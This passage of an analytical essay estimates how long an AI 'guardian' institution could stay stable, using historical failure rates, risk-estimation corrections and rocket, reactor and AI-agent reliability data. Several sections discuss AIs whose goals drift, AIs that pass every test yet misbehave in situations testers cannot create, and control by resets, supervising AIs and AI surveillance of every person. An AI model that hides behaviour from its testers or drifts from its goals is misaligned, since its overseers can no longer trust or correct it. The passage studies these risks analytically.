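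### Splitting a failure rate by cause

About 1 in 200 states ends each year. The table divides that rate among several causes, using invented shares, and then adjusts it for a guardian that no enemy could overthrow, that never died and that new technology never influenced.

| Cause of failure | Share of state endings | Annual rate for a state | Annual rate for the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 40% | 1 in 500 | 0 |
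| Rebellion | 30% | 1 in 667 | 0 |
| A ruler's death | 15% | 1 in 1,333 | 0 |
| New technology | 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 0 |
| Unexplained | 5% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A flaw shared by every copy | none | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 2,900 |

The adjustment raises the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 0.67% to 70%, but the chance of lasting a million years is still almost zero. Most of the remaining risk comes from the unexplained endings, because a forecaster can't justify removing a cause that nobody has identified. Some of those endings may have had causes that wouldn't apply to a guardian either, so the true risk could be lower.

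To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the guardian needs an annual failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, so the adjustment has to remove all but 1/50,000 of the state's rate. Even if historians could explain 999 of every 1,000 state endings, and a guardian were immune to every cause they found, the unexplained endings would still leave it with an annual failure rate of 1 in 200,000 and a 0.7% chance of lasting a million years.

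### Four causes that AI might remove

*AGI and Lock-in* argues in detail that AI could remove the main causes of failure. It gives four reasons why past governments were unstable, but doesn't claim that the list is complete or that the reasons never overlap.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would not face foreign intervention, except perhaps from aliens.

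Rulers age and die, and their successors may want something else. Software doesn't have to age, and an AI with copies in many places would be hard to assassinate.

New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop earlier if one group was so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it.

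Many governments fall to coups and revolutions. A coup usually needs soldiers or police to join in or stand aside. If AIs that shared the government's goals did those jobs, the plotters would have nobody to recruit.

Digital error correction is one of three techniques that the proposed remedies rely on. It protects stored goals by keeping several copies of each piece of data and using the version that most copies share. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about once in 330,000 times, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes errors a few hundred times rarer.

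The second technique deals with AIs whose goals shift as they learn. An institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them debate the answer. AIs that had changed less would supervise those that needed long experience to do their jobs.

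The third is dominance. An institution with unrivalled military and economic power could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person watched, and computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think stability requires far less surveillance than this, and include the example to show that control is possible.

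### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AIs would keep the intended goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, yet they concede that they "don't have arguments that knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Any unidentified sources of drift belong in the unexplained row of the table.

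They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology and so avoid most of the reasons its values would change. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years, and they put the chance that this is feasible at 20% or more.

These figures describe what people could build with enough time and effort, not what they will build. A forecaster could still use them to help set the weight on a very durable class. For example, if there is a 20% chance that extreme stability is feasible, and a 25% chance that the builders of a guardian achieve it if it is, the weight would be 5%, which happens to match the weight on the redundant machine in the four-class example. I made up the 25%, though, and the argument for feasibility doesn't help to estimate it.

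### Objections to the case for stable goals

Critics have concentrated on drift. One imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design of pleasure-producing matter that seems twice as efficient. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they all accept it, but the new design produces something other than pleasure. A guardian could similarly accept a persuasive but mistaken argument about what protecting people requires. A majority vote among copies of the guardian would not help, because every copy would make the same mistake.

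*AGI and Lock-in* addresses part of this problem. If copies of the AI reached different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order, that would be a warning sign. Less-informed versions could also question better-informed ones. If they still disagreed, the institution could refuse to consider the subject any further or, in the extreme case, halt all progress in philosophy.

The critic doubted that any filter could catch every piece of dangerous reasoning. One respondent said the institution could be extremely conservative, giving most of its AIs narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics, but called this a bad idea. It would be especially bad for a guardian, which has to judge whether unfamiliar technologies are safe, because those judgements often raise philosophical questions. A guardian that stopped thinking about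 these questions might keep its goals perfectly and still fail to recognise a threat.

Another objection is that the feasibility of a stable society matters less than what people would have to give up for it. If the only way to make a society stable destroyed 99% of what it could have achieved, few people would choose it. This also affects forecasts, because builders who think the safest design requires too great a sacrifice will build a less durable one.

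### Causes that interact

When causes of failure act independently, removing one subtracts its rate from the total. Dictators show why this can give the wrong answer. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described using a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power. When he modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders never aged, their average reign rose by only four years, from about 12 to about 16. Ending ageing would therefore lower their annual failure rate by only about a quarter, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 16.

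Sandberg explained that few dictators die at home in bed. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as a new ruler gets rid of competitors, and slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most dictators lose power to the people around them, who might get fed up waiting for a ruler who never died. If so, removing ageing would make coups more common, and even the estimate of four extra years could be too high.

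The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees. According to Wiblin and Harris, he gave an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. At Sandberg's average rate, a ruler would have less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to 2018. The two figures could both be right, because Stalin was far from an average dictator and had already eliminated his rivals. The average is also a poor guide to the few rulers who might hold on for a thousand years if they could live that long, and those rulers matter most for a guardian.

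Part of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. *When Dictators Die* (2016) finds that a dictator's death in office usually does not lead to regime change. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be true, since a regime can outlive its founder and still abandon the founder's policies. Removing succession might therefore do little to prevent a guardian's overthrow but a great deal to prevent a change in its goals.

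The cause of a trend can also be hard to identify. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, notes that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Dictators may be living longer or may have become better at keeping power, and a forecaster who wants to remove only one of these effects has to separate them first.

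The same difficulty arises when a state has two enemies at once. Suppose 100 states fell, 30 to invasion alone, 30 to rebellion alone and 40 to both. If those 40 would have survived either threat by itself, preventing invasions would have saved 70 states, and so would preventing rebellions. If either threat alone would have destroyed them, preventing invasions would have saved only 30. The historical record may look the same in both cases, so invasion could account for anything from 30% to 70% of the failure rate.

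This wouldn't matter if a guardian removed every cause completely. But the remedies in *AGI and Lock-in* depend heavily on one another, because most of them need AIs that reliably keep their goals. If those AIs drifted, the guards would become potential rebels, resets would rely on untrustworthy supervisors, and the AIs watching for foreign threats might ignore them. A forecaster who gives each remedy a 10% chance of failing and assumes the failures are independent will greatly underestimate the chance that all the remedies fail together.

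### Causes that only a guardian would have

The most important new cause is probably a flaw shared by every copy. *AGI and Lock-in* refers readers to a calculation of how much storage a civilisation would need to preserve a large file for a billion years. The calculation uses five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any day, and assumes that someone replaces a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is

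0.001⁵ = 1 in 1,000 trillion,

which comes to about 1 in 2.7 trillion a year, or a 0.04% chance of losing the file at some point in a billion years.

These sites would have nearly two incidents a year between them. If one incident in a million affected all five sites, the file's failure rate would rise to about 1 in 550,000 a year, roughly five million times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The file's chance of lasting a million years would fall to 16%.

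Other new causes of failure follow from the remedies. Concentrating power removes rivals, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their main uncertainty about dominance is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. Testing can also miss failures, because some situations are easy for an AI to recognise but practically impossible for its testers to create, such as being given the factors of an enormous number. An AI could behave well in every test and badly only in such a situation. Finnveden et al. suggest closer supervision in unprecedented situations and tools that show what an AI is thinking, but they remain unsure how well people will be able to interpret future AIs.

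A guardian also has duties that a merely stable institution lacks. An AI civilisation could get through the dark years after an asteroid impact on nuclear power, but a guardian would also have to feed everyone. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose a risk to humanity of about 1 in 10,000 a century. That is 1 in a million a year, as high as the extinction rate for mammal species. A guardian would have to reduce this risk substantially to have a good chance of protecting people for a million years.

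The guardian might also face incompatible instructions. For example, its makers might tell it to keep power, obey the public and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology then led the public to want the guardian gone, it would have to break one of those instructions.

### Pulling an estimate back towards its class

After making these adjustments, a designer might arrive at a very low failure rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction for forecasts of this kind, which experts tend to make too extreme. They described an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If the editor's impressions had no connection with sales, the best forecast would be 4,000, and if they were a perfect guide, it would be 12,000. In all other cases, it should lie in between:

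forecast = class average + p × (inside estimate − class average).

The predictability factor p is between 0 and 1 and equals the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes. If there are no records, the editor can estimate how often they would correctly pick the better seller from two manuscripts. An estimate of 80% gives p = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

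For a guardian, it makes sense to apply the correction to the logarithms of the failure rates, since they differ by so many orders of magnitude. The logarithm of 1 in 200, the rate for states, is about −2.3, and the logarithm of the designer's 1 in a billion is −9. With a factor of 0.3, the corrected logarithm is

−2.3 + 0.3 × (−9 + 2.3) ≈ −4.3,

or about 1 in 20,000 a year. Applying the same factor to the rates themselves would give about 1 in 290, so the choice of scale matters a great deal.

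| Predictability factor | Corrected annual rate | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 200 | 0.67% | practically nil |
| 0.3 | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | practically nil |
| 0.5 | 1 in 450,000 | 99.8% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A factor of 0.3 corresponds to correctly picking the longer-lasting of two guardians 65% of the time, and a factor of 0.7 to doing so 85% of the time. Nobody knows which factor is closer to the truth, yet the million-year estimate rises from almost nothing at 0.3 to 90% at 0.7.

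The choice of reference class matters as much as the adjustment factor. If we start from species instead of states, a factor of 0.3 gives a failure rate of 1 in 8 million per year and an 88% chance of lasting a million years. On a log scale, the correction is a weighted geometric mean, so it is also sensitive to exaggerated claims of reliability.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and that it will very rarely predict an outcome beyond anything seen before, which a million-year guardian would be. They answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others. Under their method, a weak forecast reduces uncertainty only slightly. With a factor of 0.3, the range of plausible values is still 95% as wide as for the whole class, so 1 in 20,000 is only the middle of a very wide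 range.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

A designer's estimate may also depend on an argument that is simply wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it was, the overall probability is just over 1 in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw.

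For a guardian, let X be failure within a million years. A rate of 1 in a billion a year gives a risk of 0.1% over that period. If a forecaster has 90% trust in the designer's argument and thinks that the guardian would almost certainly fail if the argument was wrong, the total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

The risk is about 10%, a hundred times the designer's calculated figure of 0.1%. Better engineering that lowered the calculated risk to 1 in a million would reduce the total only from 10.1% to 10.0%.

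Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its theory may be inadequate, its model may leave out something important, or its calculations may contain a mistake. For a guardian, the theory might be that an AI's goals stay fixed as it learns, and the model might be a list of everything that could go wrong. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has a 96% chance of being adequate when the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, then the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound.

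The calculations themselves may also contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results. A bug in the standard Java library's search program went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A guardian's software would also have to handle conditions that its testers never tried.

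One objection is that a flaw in the calculation could just as easily make the true risk lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. But doubt about a calculation doesn't raise every small probability. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who enters a lottery that may be fixed. That possibility doesn't change his chance of winning, because there is no more reason to suspect that someone fixed it for him than for anyone else.

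The result therefore depends on what to expect if the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the method to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. One physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the safety assessment might have a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. That chance is a ceiling on the risk, which could be far lower, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a collider dangerous. A guardian's case is worse, because without a sound argument for its durability a forecaster must rely on the reference classes, most of which imply near-certain failure over a million years. With the weights for organisations, states and species from the four-class example, the chance of failure if the argument fails would be 94%, and the total risk would be 9.5% instead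 of 10%.

A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the guardian's million-year risk falls to about 1.1%. Two arguments from the same design team would probably share some assumptions, so the risk would fall by less.

The two corrections can give very different answers. A predictability factor of 0.3 makes million-year survival practically impossible, whereas 30% trust in the argument gives the guardian about a 30% chance of surviving that long. The first correction treats the designer's estimate as a noisy measurement and produces an intermediate failure rate, while the second treats the estimate as either right or worthless. The second seems closer to how estimates for a guardian go wrong, because a single missed cause can determine the whole failure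 rate, but it is still too simple, since a flawed argument might have missed only a minor cause.

### The Space Shuttle

The example assumed 90% trust, and the record of earlier inside estimates can help test that assumption. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's management. Feynman noted that, at management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

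The Shuttle made 135 flights, and two of them, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, ended with the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At management's rate, it would have been less than 1 in a million.

Management had an outside view available and chose not to use it. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman adjusted this figure in the way described above, removing early design errors to get about 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned rockets and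 that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They had excluded a whole class of failures because the consequences would be terrible, without showing that the causes of those failures were absent.

The officials also misread warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before one failed on Challenger, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to the full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. A crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam would show that the design had failed, not that it had a margin of safety.

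NASA's knowledge of the Shuttle's risk improved with experience. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a detailed risk assessment that NASA kept revising. A later NASA study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, worked backwards through the programme and found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, according to a news report reposted by collectSPACE. If the later risk was near 1 in 100, the first crew faced a risk of something like 1 in 10. John Shannon, the programme's manager, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time, and a guardian's builders would be in the same position when they first deployed it.

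### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have made more careful and more accurate estimates. In 1975 the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about 0.7 meltdowns. But three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had damaged the cores of five reactors.

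The observed rate is about 1 in 4,800 a year counting each accident once, or 1 in 2,900 counting each reactor involved, so the prediction was too low by a factor of four to seven. The comparison is rough because the study covered American designs while Chernobyl was a Soviet one, and because including smaller fuel melts would raise the observed rate.

The two counts differ because of Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors that had separate cores and cooling systems but stood on the same stretch of coast. If reactors melted down independently at the predicted rate, the chance of those three melting down in the same year would be 1 in 8 trillion.

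### When inside estimates do better

The inside view did well in some of these cases. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 for the Shuttle as a whole was fairly accurate, and arguably better than the estimate from the rocket record. Each Shuttle used two solid rockets, so at a failure rate of 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 per rocket, we would expect boosters alone to have destroyed between three and five Shuttles in 135 flights, but they destroyed one. The engineers knew how the Shuttle's boosters differed from earlier rockets, and some of those differences did make them safer.

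Estimates for the main engines are harder to score. Feynman recorded failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 from management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. The main engines never caused the loss of a Shuttle in 135 flights. This fits the most optimistic estimates, but there would also have been a 26% chance of no losses if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight.

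The *Reactor Safety Study* also identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, which a simple failure count could not have done. Regulators were then concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a stuck valve and operators who misunderstood what it was doing. Knowing what is likely to go wrong can be useful even when the estimated overall rate is several times too low.

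Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. But when weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, it fell outside them about as often as the stated probabilities implied. Forecasters see similar patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome within a day. An engineer who has built a thousand pumps may have comparable experience, but the designer of the first guardian would have none with guardians.

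The size of past errors gives some idea of how much to discount a designer's claim. If a guardian's designer made the same proportional error as the *Reactor Safety Study*, a claimed rate of 1 in a billion would be about 1 in 140 million at worst, and the guardian would still have a 99% chance of lasting a million years. If the designer were wrong by a factor of about 1,500, as the Shuttle's managers were, the rate would be 1 in 670,000 and the chance would fall to 22%. In both cases the makers had already built and tested similar machines, so the first estimate for a guardian could be wrong by a larger factor.

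## Whether any observation constrains the estimate

The weights, the predictability factor and the trust in a designer's argument are all judgements, and changing any of them can move the million-year estimate from near zero to near certainty. An observation that ruled out part of this range would make those judgements matter less. Critics of AI risk forecasts doubt that any such observation exists for events like these.

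### The case that nothing does

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement.

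Induction requires a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing one always takes some intuition, and that the difficulty is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses as the reference class, which is tolerable for an insurer. But they think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

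Deduction requires a theory that both sides trust. Asteroid researchers have one. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, so researchers can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or government.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few on either side changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less.

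Track records can't easily show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts, under a common scoring rule, to be confident of identifying the better one. This assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has answered.

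### Later rounds and replies

The tournament's organisers have since scored its short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave a 21.4% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%.

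This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, if that estimate depended on slow progress. It doesn't directly support the experts' 3%, because someone can expect fast progress and still think the result will be safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panel members raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The next wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. That is a broader event than extinction, so the answers can't simply replace the 2022 medians.

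Defenders of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future even without numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and readers will disagree about what it means. Numbers also let readers see when forecasters change their minds. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That is a good argument for forecasting events that give warning and then happen or don't, but it is weaker for a guardian AI because nobody will ever be able to score a million-year forecast.

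Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought policies should also help if it is high.

Part of their answer is the political argument that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof, because a liberal state owes its citizens reasons they could accept. This determines who has to produce evidence, but it can't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

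Most of the argument applies to a guardian, and the part about the burden of proof applies more strongly. A guardian's supporters would be asking everyone to live under a very powerful system because its estimated failure rate was low. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly worry about inflated estimates, because people now use those to argue for restrictions. But they add that possible underestimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone based restrictive policies on low estimates, as a guardian's supporters would.

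The argument that no observation constrains the estimate is weakest for breakdown. Engineers have a theory of how copying protects stored data, and they can test it against drive failures, which happen every day. Neither the theory nor the tests cover the risk that the AI's goals change or that a rival defeats it.

### The first flights of new rockets

Regulators sometimes have to estimate the failure probability of a machine that has never run, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does when it licenses commercial launches of new rockets. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, section 450.131 of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires the estimate to account for all previous flights of "vehicles developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once a rocket has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own flights. Since March 2026, the FAA has issued all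 its launch licences under the rules that include this section (FAA 2026).

Investigators have counted early failures in several ways.

| Rockets counted | Flights | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| First two flights, new rockets from new operators | 67 | 19 | 28% |
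| First two flights, new or heavily modified rockets from experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 151 | 15 | 10% |

The first two rows come from the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), the third from Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, the fourth from the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* (2025 draft guidance), and the last from Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018). Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new if it had, for example, a different upper stage, which helps explain their low figure.

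The choice of reference class changes the rocket estimate by a factor of about seven, from 10% to 73%, but it changes a guardian's estimated annual failure rate by a factor of millions. Rocket engineers also have enough flights to test their classes. In its draft guidance, the FAA divides the 67 flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. In one group, 10 of 14 flights failed, so it clearly needs its own estimate. In the other two, 4 of 27 and 5 of 26 flights failed, and these rates are too close to justify separating the groups.

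New rockets improve quickly. In Slingshot Aerospace's data, 7 of 26 second flights failed, then 1 of 18 third flights and none of 12 fifth flights. Some of this improvement is selection, since Terran 1, RS-1 and Zhuque-1 each failed once and never flew again. But engineers also find faults by flying. Cross and Vesely explain that detailed engineering models usually describe a mature rocket, so they leave out much of the early risk from design errors, poor quality control and faulty installation. The risk of failure on a first flight can be ten times the model's estimate.

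Experience does not remove all the risk. The failure rate for orbital launches is still above 5% and has hardly improved in fifty years, according to *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures over the Past 20 Years* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024).

A first guardian would resemble a first rocket in that nobody could test the whole system in real conditions before relying on it. If a forecaster therefore adds a 10% to 73% chance that the guardian fails soon after its builders switch it on, its chance of lasting a million years in the four-class example falls from 10.5% to between 9.5% and 2.8%. This correction is useful and rests on hundreds of real outcomes, but it doesn't help estimate the risk of failure after the guardian's early years, because a rocket's flight is over in minutes or hours. The comparison is also limited because a guardian's builders, unlike a rocket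 company, might not get the chance to learn from a failure and build another.

Developers with no earlier success failed much more often than experienced ones, and this may be the most transferable finding. A forecaster can check a guardian's developers the same way, by asking how their previous AI systems performed when first deployed.

### The half-lives of AI agents

Under the launch rule, operators must also assume a constant failure rate within each phase of flight unless they have "clear and convincing evidence" of a different one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) begins with a similar assumption about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success.

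Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute ones. With a constant failure rate, 80% success would be expected on 19-minute tasks, which is close to the measured result. Ord suggested that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that agents fail the whole task if they fail any part, because they are bad at recovering from mistakes.

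People's results fitted a constant failure rate less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so it should be 0.4%. The gap between people's results and the constant-rate prediction is therefore much bigger than Ord's paper suggests. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

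The agents don't perfectly fit a constant failure rate either. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. With a constant failure rate, they would be about three times shorter. In February 2026, Ord accepted Gus Hamilton's finding that the failure rate falls and gave up the assumption that it is constant.

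That finding is now in doubt too. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. The same curves would appear if the rate were constant within each task but higher for hard tasks than for easy ones, just as each of Proschan's aircraft had its own constant rate.

Running the same task several times can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. At a constant rate, two runs of a half-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of an hour-long one, because the agent does an hour's work either way. If both short runs succeed more often than that, the second half of a long task must be riskier than a fresh start. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that compared single runs with sets of four. At a constant rate, the task length at which four runs have an even chance of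 all succeeding should be four times shorter than the length for one run. It was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which in Zhao's model means that the failure rate rises during a task.

This comparison works only if the first half of an hour-long task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, but the results are a reason for caution about judging long service from short trials, because the same work can become harder as part of a longer task.

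### From hours to centuries

Extrapolating METR's measurements of AI agents to a million years is almost meaningless, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and no person has worked on a task for that long. METR found that the length of task agents could complete in half of their attempts was doubling every seven months. That length was 59 minutes in early 2025, so reaching a million years would take 33 more doublings, which at that pace would happen in about 2044.

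The tasks differ from guardianship in other ways. Ord notes that computers could score all of METR's tasks automatically, that agents did not interact with other agents, and that limits on resources were lax. A guardian might face enemies, and nobody could score it until something went wrong. An agent also starts each task afresh, whereas a guardian would carry its experience, and perhaps its mistakes, from one century to the next. However, a guardian could make and correct many errors without permanently ceasing to protect anyone, so counting every failed task as a guardian failure would be too pessimistic.

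Most failed tasks are evidence about competence. The rate at which agents knowingly depart from their instructions would be more relevant to the risk that a guardian's goals change. As with Miller's historical precedents, a list of incidents gives no rate without the total time that agents ran. Testers would also have to allow for unnoticed incidents. Even then, the rate would include agents that overstep their instructions once and then carry on, which is different from a guardian abandoning its purpose for good.

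The precision required is also far beyond current tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says its data are too limited to measure confidently which tasks agents complete 95% of the time. Ord reports that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they predict for 99% reliability.

Testers would need about 30 million years of failure-free operation to show with 95% confidence that a guardian met the million-year target, a failure risk of about 1 in 10 million a year. They could accumulate those years by running a million copies for 30 years, but this would work only for faults that strike copies independently, because a shared flaw that takes 40 years to appear would not show up in any of them.

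### A thousand years without failure

The guardian's own record would avoid the problem of comparing it with other systems. In the four-class example, 1,000 years without failure would raise the combined weight on species and redundant machines from 20% to 99%.

The same thousand years would barely help to distinguish the two durable classes, because survival for that long is nearly certain under both. Their weights stay at 3 to 1 in favour of species. It would take about 3.4 million years without failure to make the machine class ten times as likely as the species class, which is too long for the result to be of much use to the people who wanted the forecast.

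Any estimate for the next million years drawn from the record therefore depends on what the forecaster assumed before the record began. The table compares four starting assumptions. The FAA's 2005 guide accepts the last one for rockets with at least two flights, and here each year counts as a flight.

| Starting assumption about the annual failure rate | Chance of lasting a million years, at the start | Chance of lasting another million, after 1,000 years |
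|---|---|---|
| The four classes and their weights | 10.5% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion, each order of magnitude equally likely | 42% | 56% |
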